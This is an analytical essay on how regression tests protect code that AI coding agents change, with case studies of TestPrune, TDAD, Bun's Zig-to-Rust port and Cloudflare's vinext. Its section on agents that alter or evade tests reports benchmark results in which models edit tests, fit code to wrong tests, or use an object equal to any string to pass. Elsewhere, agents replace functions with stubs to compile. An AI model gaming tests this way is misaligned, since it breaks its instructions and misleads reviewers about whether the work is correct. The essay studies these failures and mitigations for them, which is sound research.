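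Tests can avoid some solution bias by checking a result that a user would see. A bug in the database Redis let a script write a number in scientific notation, which another command then refused to read. One correct patch changed the code that runs scripts, and another changed a library that converts numbers to text. A test that runs a script and reads back the stored value accepts both patches, while one that checks for a call to a particular helper function would reject at least one.

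### Too strict as well as too loose

Let A(T) be the set of programs that pass every test in the suite T, and let G be the set of programs the user would accept. Weak specification means that A(T) contains programs outside G, and solution bias means that G contains programs outside A(T). Adding a test can only remove programs from A(T), so it can reduce weak specification but not solution bias. To reduce solution bias, somebody has to loosen or delete a test.

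This affects anyone who adds regression tests before letting an agent change a program. The easiest way to write them is to record what the program does now, bugs included. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment with UnsatGuided, a method that gives a repair tool extra tests generated from the buggy program. The tool introduced fewer regressions in 16 of 19 relevant cases. Incomplete fixes improved in two cases and got worse in two.

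The recorded behavior may be accidental even when it isn't a bug. Suppose pytest had adopted the test with the 42-character limit, and a user later asked an agent to show longer values in full. The test would fail on a correct change, and the agent would have to give up the change or edit the test. The agent couldn't tell from the failure alone whether anyone relied on the limit.

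## TestPrune and TDAD: which existing tests an agent runs

A test protects old behavior only if the agent runs it. If the agent runs a subset S of the suite T, it can stop at any program in A(S), the set of programs that pass the tests in S. A(S) contains everything in A(T) and usually more, since a skipped test may be the only one that rules out a particular fault. Editing or deleting a test loosens the suite in the same way.

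### Why agents run only some of the tests

Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?*, counted an average of 11,769 tests per problem in SWE-bench Verified. Running all of a problem's tests took nearly 24 minutes on average, and more than 37 minutes for the machine-learning library scikit-learn. At the average run time, an agent that revised its patch ten times and ran every test after each revision would spend about four hours on tests.

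Language models can also process only a limited amount of text at once. Output from thousands of tests uses up that space, and failures unrelated to the change can mislead the agent.

Some agents struggle to run a project's tests at all. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied 1,200 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified in *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*. On one Django problem, Claude Code tried to run the same tests the same way eight times and kept getting the same module error.

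Even when the tests run, it can be unclear which ones matter, because a test may reach a function only through several other functions. According to *PerfAgent* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), agents that optimize code tend to run a narrow range of tests, so their changes to core library code can break distant features unnoticed.

Regression test selection is an older answer to this problem. *Synapse* (2026) calls a selection safe if it contains every test whose outcome the change can affect. In a deterministic program, a test that never reaches the changed code behaves as it did before. A tool can therefore record which code each test runs and, after a change, select only the tests that ran the changed parts. Deng and colleagues did this with the pytest-testmon plugin, which cut the number of tests by 66% to 99% on one benchmark and by 47% to 98% on another. They write that the method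 misses no regressions, but that requires complete records. The plugin tracks Python code, and in 59% of the first benchmark's tasks the human expert had also changed code in other languages, such as C.

A safe selection can find only what the full suite would find. *IssueExec* (2026) examined 929 issues from 18 Python projects and found that existing tests ran 97% of the files that the developers' fixes changed, but only 67% of the functions. No selection from the existing tests would run the remaining functions.

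### TestPrune: about nine tests per issue

Coverage records are easy to use once there is a change to look up. TestPrune, the tool that Chen and colleagues built, has to choose tests before the agent has written a patch, so it predicts where the change will be:

1. A language model reads the issue and names the files, then the functions, that probably need changing.
2. The model picks ten test files that seem relevant. It sees the issue, the suspected functions, and a list of test files with the modules each one imports.
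3. TestPrune runs the passing tests in those files and records which lines of the suspected functions each test covers. If none of them reach those functions, it asks the model for more files.
4. It selects the test that covers the most lines, crosses those lines off, and repeats until no test adds anything. If two or three tests tie, it takes them all. If more tie, the model chooses among them.

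This leaves an average of nine tests, which take 52 seconds to run. About 63% of the selected tests run a function that needed changing. Together, the selected tests cover an average of 71% of the lines that the full suite covers in those functions.

However, an average of 528 tests per problem in SWE-bench Verified run those functions, so nine tests are far from a safe selection. Choosing by line coverage also favors tests that reach different code over tests that try different inputs. Each of the five tests for `fee` runs the `if` and one `return`, so all five would tie. The model would then choose among them, and might leave out the only test with a member.

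Chen and colleagues gave two agents a command that runs the selected tests and told them to use it before starting and after each candidate patch. Selecting the tests costs at most about $0.05 per issue.

| Agent and model | Benchmark | Issues resolved without TestPrune | With TestPrune | Agent's average cost per issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | SWE-bench Lite (300) | 170 (56.7%) | 186 (62.0%) | $1.18, then $0.91 |
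| TRAE, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | SWE-bench Verified (500) | 325 (65.0%) | 351 (70.2%) | $0.62, then $0.57 |

These are resolution rates, so they don't show how much of the gain came from preventing regressions. Some of it came from helping the agent find the right code to change. In one Django problem, SWE-agent had originally patched the wrong function, and the name of a selected test led it to the right one.

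The selected tests can also give false reassurance. With TestPrune, SWE-agent failed to resolve eight issues that it had resolved without it, and TRAE failed to resolve 17. In most of these cases the tests covered a function's general behavior but not the reported bug, so they all passed and the agent stopped looking.

### The empty directory

An old test can help an agent correct a patch, as in one Django issue that TRAE had failed to resolve without TestPrune. The patch had to let Django load migrations (scripts that change a database's structure) from directories without an `__init__.py` file.

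With TestPrune, the TRAE agent explored the code and ran the selected tests, which all passed. It wrote its first patch at step 25 and ran the tests again, and `test_load_empty_dir` failed because the patched program no longer handled an empty directory gracefully. The issue was about directories that contained migrations, so an agent focused on it could easily overlook empty ones. TRAE compared the expected and actual results, revised the patch over the next six steps, and ended with a correct fix.

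The initial run made the later failure informative. Since the test had passed on the untouched code, the patch was the likely cause.

On another Django problem, the agent made the same mistake with and without TestPrune. Its first fix repaired queries that followed several relationships but broke those that followed one. With the selected tests, the agent found the error as soon as it ran them and had a correct fix six steps later. Without them, it spent 63 steps on the one test the issue mentioned and on its own scripts. After it found the error, it spent more than 50 steps fixing, breaking and reverting code, and finished with a wrong patch. That run cost $3.74, compared with $1.94 for the successful one.

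### TDAD: a map from code to tests

TestPrune runs tests to find out what they cover, whereas TDAD (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) infers the connections between tests and code from the source code. It builds a graph whose nodes are files, functions, classes and tests. The edges represent calls between functions, imports between files, inheritance between classes, and links between tests and the code they exercise. To link tests to code, TDAD relies largely on names and locations, for example by matching `test_foo.py` with `foo.py`.

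For each changed file, TDAD scores the tests that might be affected:

score = 0.7 × weight + 0.3 × confidence

A test linked directly to the changed code has a weight of 0.95 and a confidence of 1, which gives a score of 0.965. A test that reaches the code through a chain of up to three calls has a weight of 0.70 and a confidence of 0.56, which gives 0.658. A test that only imports the changed file scores 0.485.

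The agent gets only 20 lines of instructions and a text file that lists the related test files for each source file. The instructions are to fix the bug, look up the related tests, run them and repair any failures.

Alonso and colleagues tried this on 100 problems from SWE-bench Verified with Qwen3-Coder 30B, a small model that ran on consumer hardware. They compared the agent's default prompt with instructions to write tests before the code (test-first), and with those instructions plus the map.

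| | Default prompt | Test-first instructions | Test-first instructions and map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues resolved | 31 | 31 | 29 |
| Patches submitted | 86 | 75 | 74 |
| Pass-to-pass tests that failed | 562 of 9,245 (6.08%) | 799 of 8,040 (9.94%) | 155 of 8,536 (1.82%) |
| Patches with at least one regression | 30.2% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

The map cut the share of broken tests by 70% compared with the default prompt, but the share of patches that broke something did not fall. Two Astropy problems account for 390 of the 407 fewer failures. Under the default prompt, the agent's patches for these problems broke every pass-to-pass test, 322 for the first and 80 for the second. With the map, its patch for the first problem broke 12 tests, and it submitted no patch for the second. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the map prevents the occasional patch that breaks many tests than that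 it makes regressions rarer.

The harm from test-first instructions is also uncertain, since three Django patches that broke every test caused 603 of the 799 failures. Alonso and colleagues suggest that the long instructions took up space the small model needed for the code, and that the agent attempted more ambitious changes without knowing which tests to check. They did not try a leading model. *From Runnable to Shippable* (2026) tested similar workflows for building web applications and found that they helped MiniMax M3 but did not consistently help Qwen3.5. In any case, a test for the requested feature doesn't check the old features.

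Analysis of source code alone also misses connections between tests and code. In *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) identified the tests that directly call changed code in ten Java projects. This method found 74% of the tests that a change had broken and the developers later updated, along with tens of thousands of tests that needed no update. TDAD follows longer chains of calls, but it can't detect connections that exist only while the program runs.

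### When the request contradicts an old test

TDAD's instruction to repair any failures works only if the old tests are still correct. If the shop raises its delivery charge from 5 to 8, the test `fee(20, False) == 5` fails, and an agent that restores the old charge to make it pass undoes the requested change. To avoid that, the agent has to compare the failing test with the request.

In *PhoenixRepair* (2026), an agent makes that comparison in advance. It goes through the tests that pass on the old program and keeps those most likely to describe behavior the fix should preserve. Keeping an outdated test penalizes correct patches, while dropping a valid one removes protection against regressions.

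Tests can also become outdated without failing. A change to jsoup altered where it put line breaks in formatted HTML, and several tests failed because they expected the old layout. Another test still passed because it removed all line breaks before comparing, and the developers rewrote it to check the layout. Shang and colleagues collected 314 such changes, gave agents the new code with the old tests, and asked them to update the tests. The agents' average F1 score, which falls if an agent misses tests or picks wrong ones, was 60% for tests that failed and 36% for outdated tests that still passed.

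The agents in that study could assume that the new code was correct, and they were told to make the tests reflect its current behavior. If the code had a regression, agents following the same instructions would make the regression the expected result in the tests.

Agents edit tests often. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that 23% of agents' commits added or modified test files, compared with 13% of other commits. Many of these edits add protection against regressions. Edits to existing tests are more surprising in performance fixes, because these should make a program faster without changing its results. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found that, of 472 performance fixes in which agents changed test files, 44% modified existing test cases. Only three fixes removed tests without adding or modifying any. Some modifications may be harmless, but a reviewer can't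 tell that from seeing the modified tests pass.

### Agents that alter or evade tests

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured what agents do when the tests and the request can't both be satisfied. They made two versions of each of 349 problems from SWE-bench Verified. One changed a single expected value to contradict the request, and the other added an assertion that contradicted an existing one. The agents could edit the test files, but they were instructed not to edit them and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. Any pass therefore meant the agent had violated its instructions.

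GPT-5 passed 76% of the problems with a changed value. On those with contradictory assertions, GPT-5 passed 54% and Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50%. The Claude models had edited the tests in more than 79% of their passing runs on those problems, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods. For example, one Django test required the same error code to equal two different strings, so GPT-5 wrapped the error code in an object that counted as equal to any string, which made both assertions pass without checking anything.

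The newest models differ widely. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) tested seven models in September and October 2026 on 20 small Python tasks, each with four correct tests and one that contradicted the specification. Each model made 120 attempts. The instructions said to follow the specification and not change the test file, but also that the task would be accepted when all tests passed.

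| Model | Edited the tests | Changed the code to fit the wrong test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 103 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 18 | 65 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9 | 69 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0 | 120 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 83 |

Much of this came from the conflicting instructions. When Ozer and Nti told the agents that the specification took priority and that they should leave the wrong test failing and report it, none of the 280 attempts broke the rules. Real requests rarely include such guidance for every outdated test. Both experiments also used planted contradictions, so their rates don't show how often agents tamper with tests in ordinary work.

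### Protecting the old tests

Making the test files read-only stops an agent from rewriting them. Zhong and colleagues found this particularly effective with Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing tests. It would have prevented few of the violations in the newer experiment, where only 27 of the 467 involved an edited test. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating in ImpossibleBench, but the agents also solved fewer of the original problems. An agent that can't see the old tests also loses the feedback that helped TRAE with the empty directory.

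Read-only tests also need an exception for requests that change old behavior. The agent can submit its test edits separately from the code, with a reason for each, and a person can check them against the request before approving them. This works only if the agent is allowed to report a conflict. When Zhong and colleagues let agents end a task by flagging it for a person, GPT-5's cheating rate on the problems with contradictory assertions fell from 54% to 9%, though Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

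Asking the agent to check itself is easier but weaker. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) includes a prompt asking the agent to run the existing tests for every file it touched and to confirm that it did not "rename, weaken, or delete" any test. But an agent's report may omit what a reviewer needs to know. In Ozer and Nti's experiment, only 30% of the violations came with a report that clearly explained the conflict.

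Running the original test suite after the agent finishes checks its work without relying on what the agent reports. A separate system takes the agent's code, restores the test files from before the change and runs all of them. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* reports that the benchmark DeepSWE, unlike SWE-bench Verified, does not reset test files before grading. The agent can still run a small selection of tests while it works, because the full suite has to run only once, at the end.

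Suppose an agent raises the shop's delivery charge to 8 as requested, accidentally drops free delivery for members, and updates every test that fails. Its own run passes, but three of the original five tests fail when they are run again on the new code. Two of these failures, for non-members with orders of 20 and 49, follow from the requested increase, so a reviewer can approve those edits. The third occurs because a member with an order of 20 now pays 8, which was not part of the request.

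Restoring the tests wouldn't have caught GPT-5's object that equals any string, because GPT-5 had changed the code to satisfy them. Catching it requires held-out tests, such as one that compares the error code with a string it should not match.

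## Bun: a port that passed every test and introduced 19 known regressions

Bun runs JavaScript and TypeScript programs outside the browser, installs packages, bundles code for websites and runs tests. People download it more than 22 million times a month. In May 2026, coding agents translated its 535,496 lines of Zig, a programming language similar to C, into Rust in 11 days. Bun's developers merged the result once it passed their entire test suite.

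The main account of the port is Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026). Sumner created Bun and directed the agents, but he isn't a neutral source. He works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and the agents ran on a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.

Sumner wanted to port Bun from Zig to Rust because of memory errors. Zig programmers must free memory themselves, and Bun kept crashing or leaking because some code freed memory too early, twice or never. Rust frees most memory automatically, and its compiler rejects many of these mistakes. Everything else was supposed to stay the same, so Sumner asked for a mechanical translation with as few changes in behavior as possible. The inputs on which behavior should not change (the set D in the first section) therefore covered nearly everything Bun could do.

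### One suite for two versions

Bun's developers had written its tests in TypeScript, which Bun runs. The tests use Bun from outside, as a user's program would, so the same tests could check both the Zig and Rust versions. If the tests had been in Zig and called internal functions, the agents would have had to translate them too, and could have made the same mistake in the program and its test. Bun also had its own complete test suite, whereas vinext, a rebuild of an existing framework, used only part of the original framework's tests.

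Bun's test runner is part of Bun, so the agents had translated it too. An error in that translation could make the runner skip tests or let failed assertions pass. Sumner checked by hand that the tests were really running.

The work went roughly like this:

1. Sumner spent about three hours with Claude on a guide to turning Zig patterns into Rust ones. Agents then worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory.
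2. After a trial on three files, up to 64 agents at a time translated all 1,448 Zig files. Two other agents reviewed every change.
3. Agents fixed about 16,000 compiler errors.
4. Agents ran the tests and repaired the Rust code until the tests passed, first on one machine and then on six combinations of operating system and processor.

In the third step, some agents got functions to compile by replacing them with stubs. If a function was pseudo-tested, its stub would also have passed every test. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and reports that the agents stopped writing stubs within hours.

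When the full suite first ran on Bun's test servers, 972 test files failed, out of about 4,170. Two days later 23 did. On May 14 a build passed on all six platforms, and Sumner merged it. These are the totals for three of the platforms:

| Platform | Test files | Tests | Assertion calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debian (Linux) | 4,174 | 60,624 | 1,386,826 |
| macOS | 4,175 | 58,850 | 1,259,953 |
| Windows | 4,173 | 57,337 | 1,007,544 |

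On Debian that makes about 23 assertion calls per test. An assertion inside a loop counts each time the loop runs, so the number of different checks is smaller than the totals suggest. Sumner's build log also shows at least three earlier builds that passed on all six platforms, followed by builds that failed. The agents were still editing the code, and some tests may have been unreliable.

Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test, but at least one may have been edited. It gave Bun's parser for TOML, a format for settings files, a table nested 25,000 levels deep and expected an error, because the Zig version would run out of stack space. The Rust version uses less stack space and parsed the whole table. This was a real change in behavior, though users would be unlikely to complain about it. To make the test pass, somebody would have had to edit it or make the parser return an error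 at a shallower depth.

### Four regressions that the tests missed

By July 8, Bun's developers knew of 19 regressions from the port and had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. Sumner explains four of them.

One broke hot reloading, which updates a web page while a developer edits its code. The fault was in an assertion, but one inside the program and not in a test. Programmers use these to stop a program when something that should be impossible happens. In Zig, `assert` is an ordinary function, so its argument runs every time. Rust's `debug_assert!` works only in debug builds, which developers use to look for problems. When the compiler makes a release build for users, it removes the whole statement. In simplified form:

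```
// Zig: the call runs in every build
assert(insertStale(file) == refresh_index);

// Rust: a release build contains no trace of this line
debug_assert!(insert_stale(file) == refresh_index);
```

The call to `insert_stale` added a file to the records that hot reloading depends on. Release builds didn't add the file, so certain React projects failed with an error when one of their files needed reloading. Debug builds worked, so only a test that ran a release build with a React project in the right state could have caught the bug. Sumner doesn't say which kind of build the tests ran on before the merge, so the suite may have lacked this scenario or only tried it on debug builds. Mutation testing, in this case removing the `insertStale` call from the old Zig code and rerunning the tests, could have shown which. If the tests still passed, the suite lacked the scenario.

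Another regression crashed Bun on certain text files. UTF-16 stores text in two-byte units, and a file can begin with a two-byte mark that identifies the encoding. When a file had this mark and an odd number of bytes after it, the Zig code divided the length by two, rounded down and ignored the last byte. The agents replaced this with a Rust library function that stops the program if the bytes don't divide evenly into pairs. A test with one such file would have caught the regression. The developers fixed it by ignoring the last byte again.

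With the filename limit, what the tests lacked was scale. Bun keeps one shared copy of each long filename in a list, and when the list is full it adds overflow blocks. Each block held 2,048 names in the Zig version. The agents put in 64 as a temporary value, and even left a comment calling it a "stand-in", but nobody replaced it before the merge. Sumner says this lowered the limit from 8.4 million filenames to 270,272. Both figures fit a main list of 8,192 names and 4,095 usable blocks:

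8,192 + 4,095 × 2,048 = 8,394,752

8,192 + 4,095 × 64 = 270,272

Real projects reached the lower limit and triggered an old bug that the agents had copied faithfully from the Zig code. At the limit, the code tried to use one more block than existed. On macOS and Linux, the Zig version ran without a check for this and would have written past the end of the list, whereas Rust's check stopped the program. As with the delivery threshold in `fee`, tests that stay below the lower limit pass whether the limit is 270,272 or 8.4 million. Detecting the difference requires a test with more than 270,272 long filenames, which few people would write without a particular reason. But a search for unfinished placeholders would have found the comment.

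The last of the four put a stray letter on the screen. Bun's messages contain markers such as `<r>`, which it replaces with codes that control the color of the text. Zig replaced the markers while compiling the program, before there were any values to insert. The Rust version inserted the values first. In Python terms:

```python
# Zig version: replace the markers, then insert the value
color(template).format(name)

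# Rust version: insert the value, then replace the markers
color(template.format(name))
```

Both lines produce the same text for a plain package name. But `bun update -i` prints names as clickable links, and the code for a link ends in a backslash. In the Rust version, that backslash came right before the next `<r>` and kept it from being read as a marker, so the `r` was printed as a letter and `oxfmt` became `oxfmtr`. To catch this, a test had to use a name formatted as a link and compare the exact text, because a search for "oxfmt" would also match "oxfmtr".

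All four mistakes are small and local, although the merged change added 1,009,272 lines. Mutation testing is based on the assumption that real faults are small and local too, and two of the four closely resemble standard mutants in which a call is deleted or a constant is changed. But Sumner chose which of the 19 regressions to describe, so the other 15 may be different.

The tests were also unlikely to catch mistakes of this kind, because people add tests for things that have gone wrong or that they can imagine going wrong. While Bun was in Zig, nobody had a reason to test whether the argument of an `assert` still ran in a release build, because Zig guaranteed it. A port removes such guarantees all at once. The guide that mapped Zig patterns to Rust could also have served as a list of what to test, since a pattern whose meaning differs between the two languages can go wrong wherever it occurs.

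### Kelley's objection

Zig's creator, Andrew Kelley, replied the next day in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026). Sumner had justified the port with a long list of bugs in the Zig version, and Kelley pointed out that the same test suite had missed all of them. "What happened to the test suite being sufficient to catch everything?" he asked. He questioned why anyone should trust those tests to check a million new lines that nobody had reviewed.

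Kelley isn't neutral either. Relations between the two projects had broken down before the port, and the post is openly hostile. The objection is still serious, and I think it is about half right.

Finding bugs that a program already has and detecting changes in its behavior are different jobs for a test suite. A regression suite finds almost no existing bugs, because the current program passes every test in it, bugs included. Suppose a shop meant to give free delivery from 45, but a programmer typed 50. The test `fee(49, False) == 5` records the fee the program currently charges on an order of 49, so it will never expose the mistake, but it will fail as soon as an agent lowers the threshold.

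The bugs that remain in a program are also a misleading sample of its programmers' mistakes, because they exclude the ones the tests caught. Suppose Bun's programmers made 1,000 mistakes over the years and the tests caught 900 in time. Users would see only the other 100, so the suite would seem to have caught nothing when it had caught 90%. If the agents then made 190 similar mistakes, the suite would catch about 171 and miss 19. I made these numbers up to end at 19, and nobody knows the real catch rate. But the 972 test files that failed at first show that the suite detected a great deal.

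The same arithmetic partly supports Kelley. If a suite catches a fixed share of mistakes, the number it misses grows with the number made, and agents translating half a million lines have many chances to make them. A suite that is good enough for a week of ordinary edits may miss far more mistakes in a rewrite.

Old bugs also show where the tests have gaps. One that Sumner lists is a crash that happened when a program reset a compression stream while the stream was still writing. Until somebody writes a test that does this, the suite can't detect the crash in the Zig code or a new fault in the same situation in the Rust code.

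Memory errors are also still possible in the Rust version. Rust lets programmers switch off some of its checks inside blocks marked `unsafe`, and in July about 4% of Bun's Rust code was in such blocks, often to call C or C++ libraries. The tests had missed many memory errors in the Zig version, so passing them is weak evidence that the `unsafe` blocks have none.

In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely names an extremely robust test suite as a condition for repeating the project, "so when the test suite passes, you know it works". That overstates what Bun's developers knew on May 14, even though their suite was about as robust as test suites get. They knew only that the port matched the old version in the behavior the tests covered.

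### Checks besides the tests

Sumner never relied on the test suite alone. Although Kelley called the code "unreviewed", agents reviewed all of it before the merge, and Sumner read a lot of it, though not all, alongside the Zig original.

Separate agents wrote and reviewed the code. In the example Sumner gives, the reviewer saw only the proposed change, without the author's reasoning, and was told to assume that the code was wrong. The code asked a library to close a pipe, a channel between two programs. The library closes a pipe shortly after the request and needs the pipe's memory until then, but Rust would have automatically freed that memory as soon as the surrounding block ended. The library would then have used the freed memory and freed it again. The code compiled and looked reasonable, but the reviewer caught the error, a kind the port was meant to eliminate, before the merge.

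Two agents checked every change, but they also missed the 19 regressions. The error in the Rust line with `debug_assert!` is hard to spot by reading because the line looks like a faithful copy of the Zig line.

After the merge, Bun's developers did 11 rounds of security review with an Anthropic tool and began fuzzing all of Bun's parsers around the clock. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and looks for failures such as crashes. Bun's fuzzer also tracks which code each input reaches, so that it can search for inputs that reach more code. By July it had run the parsers 100 billion times, which led to around 15 proposed fixes.

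Fuzzing is a good way to find inputs that nobody thought of, like the file with a stray byte, although the code that failed on that file isn't among the parsers Sumner lists. Fuzzing would be much less likely to produce 270,273 long filenames. A fuzzer that looks only for crashes would also miss `oxfmtr`, because printing an extra letter doesn't cause a crash.

Sumner and Kelley disagree about whether any fuzzing took place before the port. Sumner writes that Bun's developers were already fuzzing its programming interfaces 24 hours a day, but Kelley writes that the developers said in calls that they weren't fuzzing anything. Both accounts could be true if they describe different times.

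A more direct way to look for changes is to run the old and new versions on the same input and compare everything they produce. The browser project Ladybird (2026) did this when agents ported the front end of its JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust. The two versions produced identical bytecode on 52,898 tests from a standard JavaScript suite and 12,461 of Ladybird's own.

A comparison like that needs no assertions, so it can catch changes in code that the tests run but don't check. It would have exposed `oxfmtr` if any test had printed a package name as a link. It can't help with inputs that nobody runs, and it works better for a compiler, which always gives the same output for the same input, than for a web server. If a port is meant to fix bugs, someone also has to separate the intended differences from the regressions.

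Many of the differences were wanted. Sumner counts 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the Rust version fixes, from memory leaks to help text in the wrong color. Calling Bun's bundler 2,000 times in one process took 6,745 MB of memory in the Zig version and takes 609 MB in the Rust version. Prisma, a company that runs customers' programs on Bun, reports a similar result for a different leak. Its script passed 900 MiB after about 96 rounds on the Zig version but stayed near 118 MiB for 4,096 rounds on the Rust version.

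The port may well be a clear success, but comparing the 128 fixes with the 19 regressions doesn't establish that. The fixes include weeks of deliberate work after the merge, and one serious regression can harm users more than many small fixes help them. The fixes are also further evidence that the old test suite missed some behavior, since each one changed what Bun did and the suite had been passing with the bug in place.

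### From merge to release

The 19 regressions, one for every 28,000 lines of Zig, are impressively few, but they are only the ones someone had noticed by July 8. The latest stable release was still the Zig version then, and would be for another six weeks, so people who installed Bun in the normal way hadn't tried the port yet.

The Rust version did have many users by then, because Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had run on it since June 17. Sumner says that "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026) looked inside an installed copy and found the names of 563 Rust source files, which supports the claim that the port was in wide use. However, Claude Code is only one program, and it is unlikely to load hundreds of thousands of long filenames or hot-reload a React project.

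Others doubted that the port was finished. On July 27, Lockwood (2026) noted in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* that 11 weeks had passed without a release, and that the number of proposed changes from Bun's own coding agent still awaiting a decision had risen from 1,277 to 2,475 in 18 days. In August, Piirainen listed missed release dates in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* and counted over 5,000 open proposals from all sources. Many of these had nothing to do with the port, so the total is not a count of regressions, but it does suggest that the 11 days and $165,000 Sumner reports for the port cover only part of the work. Sumner had also written that on the day of the merge the port was ready to commit to but not to release.

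Bun 1.4, the first stable version in Rust, came out on August 20. According to its release notes, *Bun 1.4* (jarred, ciro and colleagues, 2026), it fixes over 2,900 issues. That figure covers everything since version 1.3, including work on the Zig code, so it is a poor measure of the port. More important for the test suite, the developers added 1,517 tests from the suite of Node.js, the older program that Bun is meant to replace, and now run them on every change. These tests check that Bun behaves like Node.js, regardless of what the Zig version did, so they can expose old bugs as well as new ones.

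Version 1.4.1 followed on September 4 with 202 more fixes. Version 1.4.2 came a day later, partly to repair two regressions that 1.4.1 had introduced through new work, not through the port. According to *Bun v1.4.2* (dylan, 2026), one regression made Bun's bundler give two variables the same name, so programs using the web framework Elysia wouldn't start. The developers fixed it and added a regression test.

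The other involved `AsyncLocalStorage`, which lets a server keep data about each request available while handling that request. Version 1.4.1 had made it about twice as fast, but had also made Bun keep some of that data for too long, up to an hour in the developers' example. Every lookup still returned the right value, so a test that checked only the value would have passed.

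## vinext: a framework rebuilt against part of the original's tests

Cloudflare rebuilt the web framework Next.js in February 2026, using only part of its test suite. Unlike Bun's test suite, this one belonged to another project.

Next.js is a framework for building websites with React, a library for interactive pages. Vercel develops Next.js and also hosts websites. Running Next.js sites on Cloudflare's competing hosting service meant converting the output of Next.js's build tools, and that output changed unpredictably between versions. Steve Faulkner, an engineering manager at Cloudflare, tried replacing Next.js instead and described the project in *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week*. The replacement, vinext, offers the same functions but uses a different build tool, Vite. Developers change `next` to `vinext` in a project's commands, and the rest of the project should keep working.

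Developers who switch a site to vinext therefore expect it to behave as it did before. In the notation of the first section, Next.js is the old program f, and D covers almost everything a site can do with Next.js.

### Tests as the specification

Claude wrote nearly all of the code. After a couple of hours of planning, Faulkner repeated these steps:

1. Define a task, such as the module that handles navigation between pages.
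2. Have Claude write the code and tests for it.
3. Run the test suite.
4. Merge the change if the tests pass. If they don't, give Claude the error output and let it try again.

This took over 800 sessions and about $1,100 in model usage. Other AI agents reviewed the changes. The early vinext README answered the question of who was reviewing the code with "Mostly nobody" and called the test suite "the primary quality gate".

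Because Claude wrote both the code and its tests in step 2, a misunderstanding of Next.js could end up in both. Faulkner reports that some changes looked right but didn't match Next.js. Next.js's own tests protect better against this, because its developers wrote them to describe the original. The Next.js repository has thousands of these tests, and Faulkner writes that copying from them "gave us a specification we could verify against mechanically".

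When Faulkner announced vinext, it had over 1,700 unit tests and 380 browser tests. Some came from Next.js and some from OpenNext, an earlier project for running Next.js sites on other hosts. Faulkner said vinext covered 94% of the Next.js 16 API, the functions and features that a site's code can use. He also warned that it was experimental, less than a week old and untested with meaningful traffic at scale, but one customer was already using it in production for a test version of the US government site CIO.gov.

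### What the 94% counted

According to feedthejim, a Next.js developer, "coverage" here was Cloudflare's score for itself on a 52-item checklist it had written. It didn't measure the share of code that tests run. The README listed 94% of the API as having "full or partial support", which is about 49 of the 52 items.

As feedthejim pointed out, the 94% was not a share of Next.js's 13,708 test cases. As an example, feedthejim gave parallel routes, which let one page show several sections that change independently. A feature checklist would list them as one item, but vinext had 15 tests for them and Next.js had 90. All of vinext's tests checked the page as the server first produced it. Next.js had more because the difficult part happens in the browser, where a section has to keep its state while the user moves around the site.

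Feedthejim, who works on the competing product, called the figure a "cherry-picked vanity metric". That is harsh, since Faulkner had written "API surface", not "tests". But the newsletter Bytes did misread the figure, reporting in *Cloudflare rebuilt Next.js on Vite* that vinext passed about 94% of more than 2,000 tests. InfoQ (2026) described all 380 browser tests as copied from Next.js, although Faulkner had said only that they included copied ones.

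The ratio of vinext's roughly 2,080 tests to Next.js's 13,708, about 15%, isn't a fair measure of compatibility either. Claude wrote many of vinext's tests itself, and some of the Next.js tests cover Next.js's build tools or Vercel's hosting, which vinext replaces. A useful figure would be the share of relevant Next.js tests that vinext passes, but the project hadn't gone through the Next.js suite to decide which tests are relevant.

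### The test that nobody copied

The project's own records show what this omission cost. Next.js lets a site define middleware, a function that runs before a request reaches a page. Sites often use it to turn away visitors who haven't logged in. Next.js expects the function in a particular file, and if the file doesn't export it (make it available to other code), Next.js stops with an error. Early vinext carried on without the function. In simplified Python, the difference was roughly this:

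```python
# Next.js
check = exports.get("middleware")
if check is None:
    raise Error("the file must export a function")
check(request)

# Early vinext
check = exports.get("middleware")
if check is not None:
    check(request)
```

If a developer misspelled the function's name, the Next.js site would fail with an error the developer would probably notice, whereas the vinext site would appear to work but let every request through unprotected.

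Next.js has a test for this mistake, in a directory called `proxy-missing-export`. Issue 204 in vinext's public tracker, which southpolesteve titled *Systematic audit of Next.js test suite (file-by-file)*, explains why vinext didn't have that test. The project had chosen tests feature by feature, listing what vinext implemented and then looking for Next.js tests of each item. Middleware already had tests, so it counted as covered, and nobody opened the directory with this test. The issue concludes that the project should have asked "what does Next.js test, and do we match?"

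Copying only some of a suite's tests makes it a less strict specification, just as running only some of them does. Here the tests were selected by feature, which mostly leaves out error tests because nobody lists "stops when the middleware file is wrong" as a feature. A random selection would have missed ordinary tests and error tests alike. As with AuthZForce's check for too few inputs and SymPy's check for imaginary coordinates, the tests covered input that the program should accept but not the input that it should reject.

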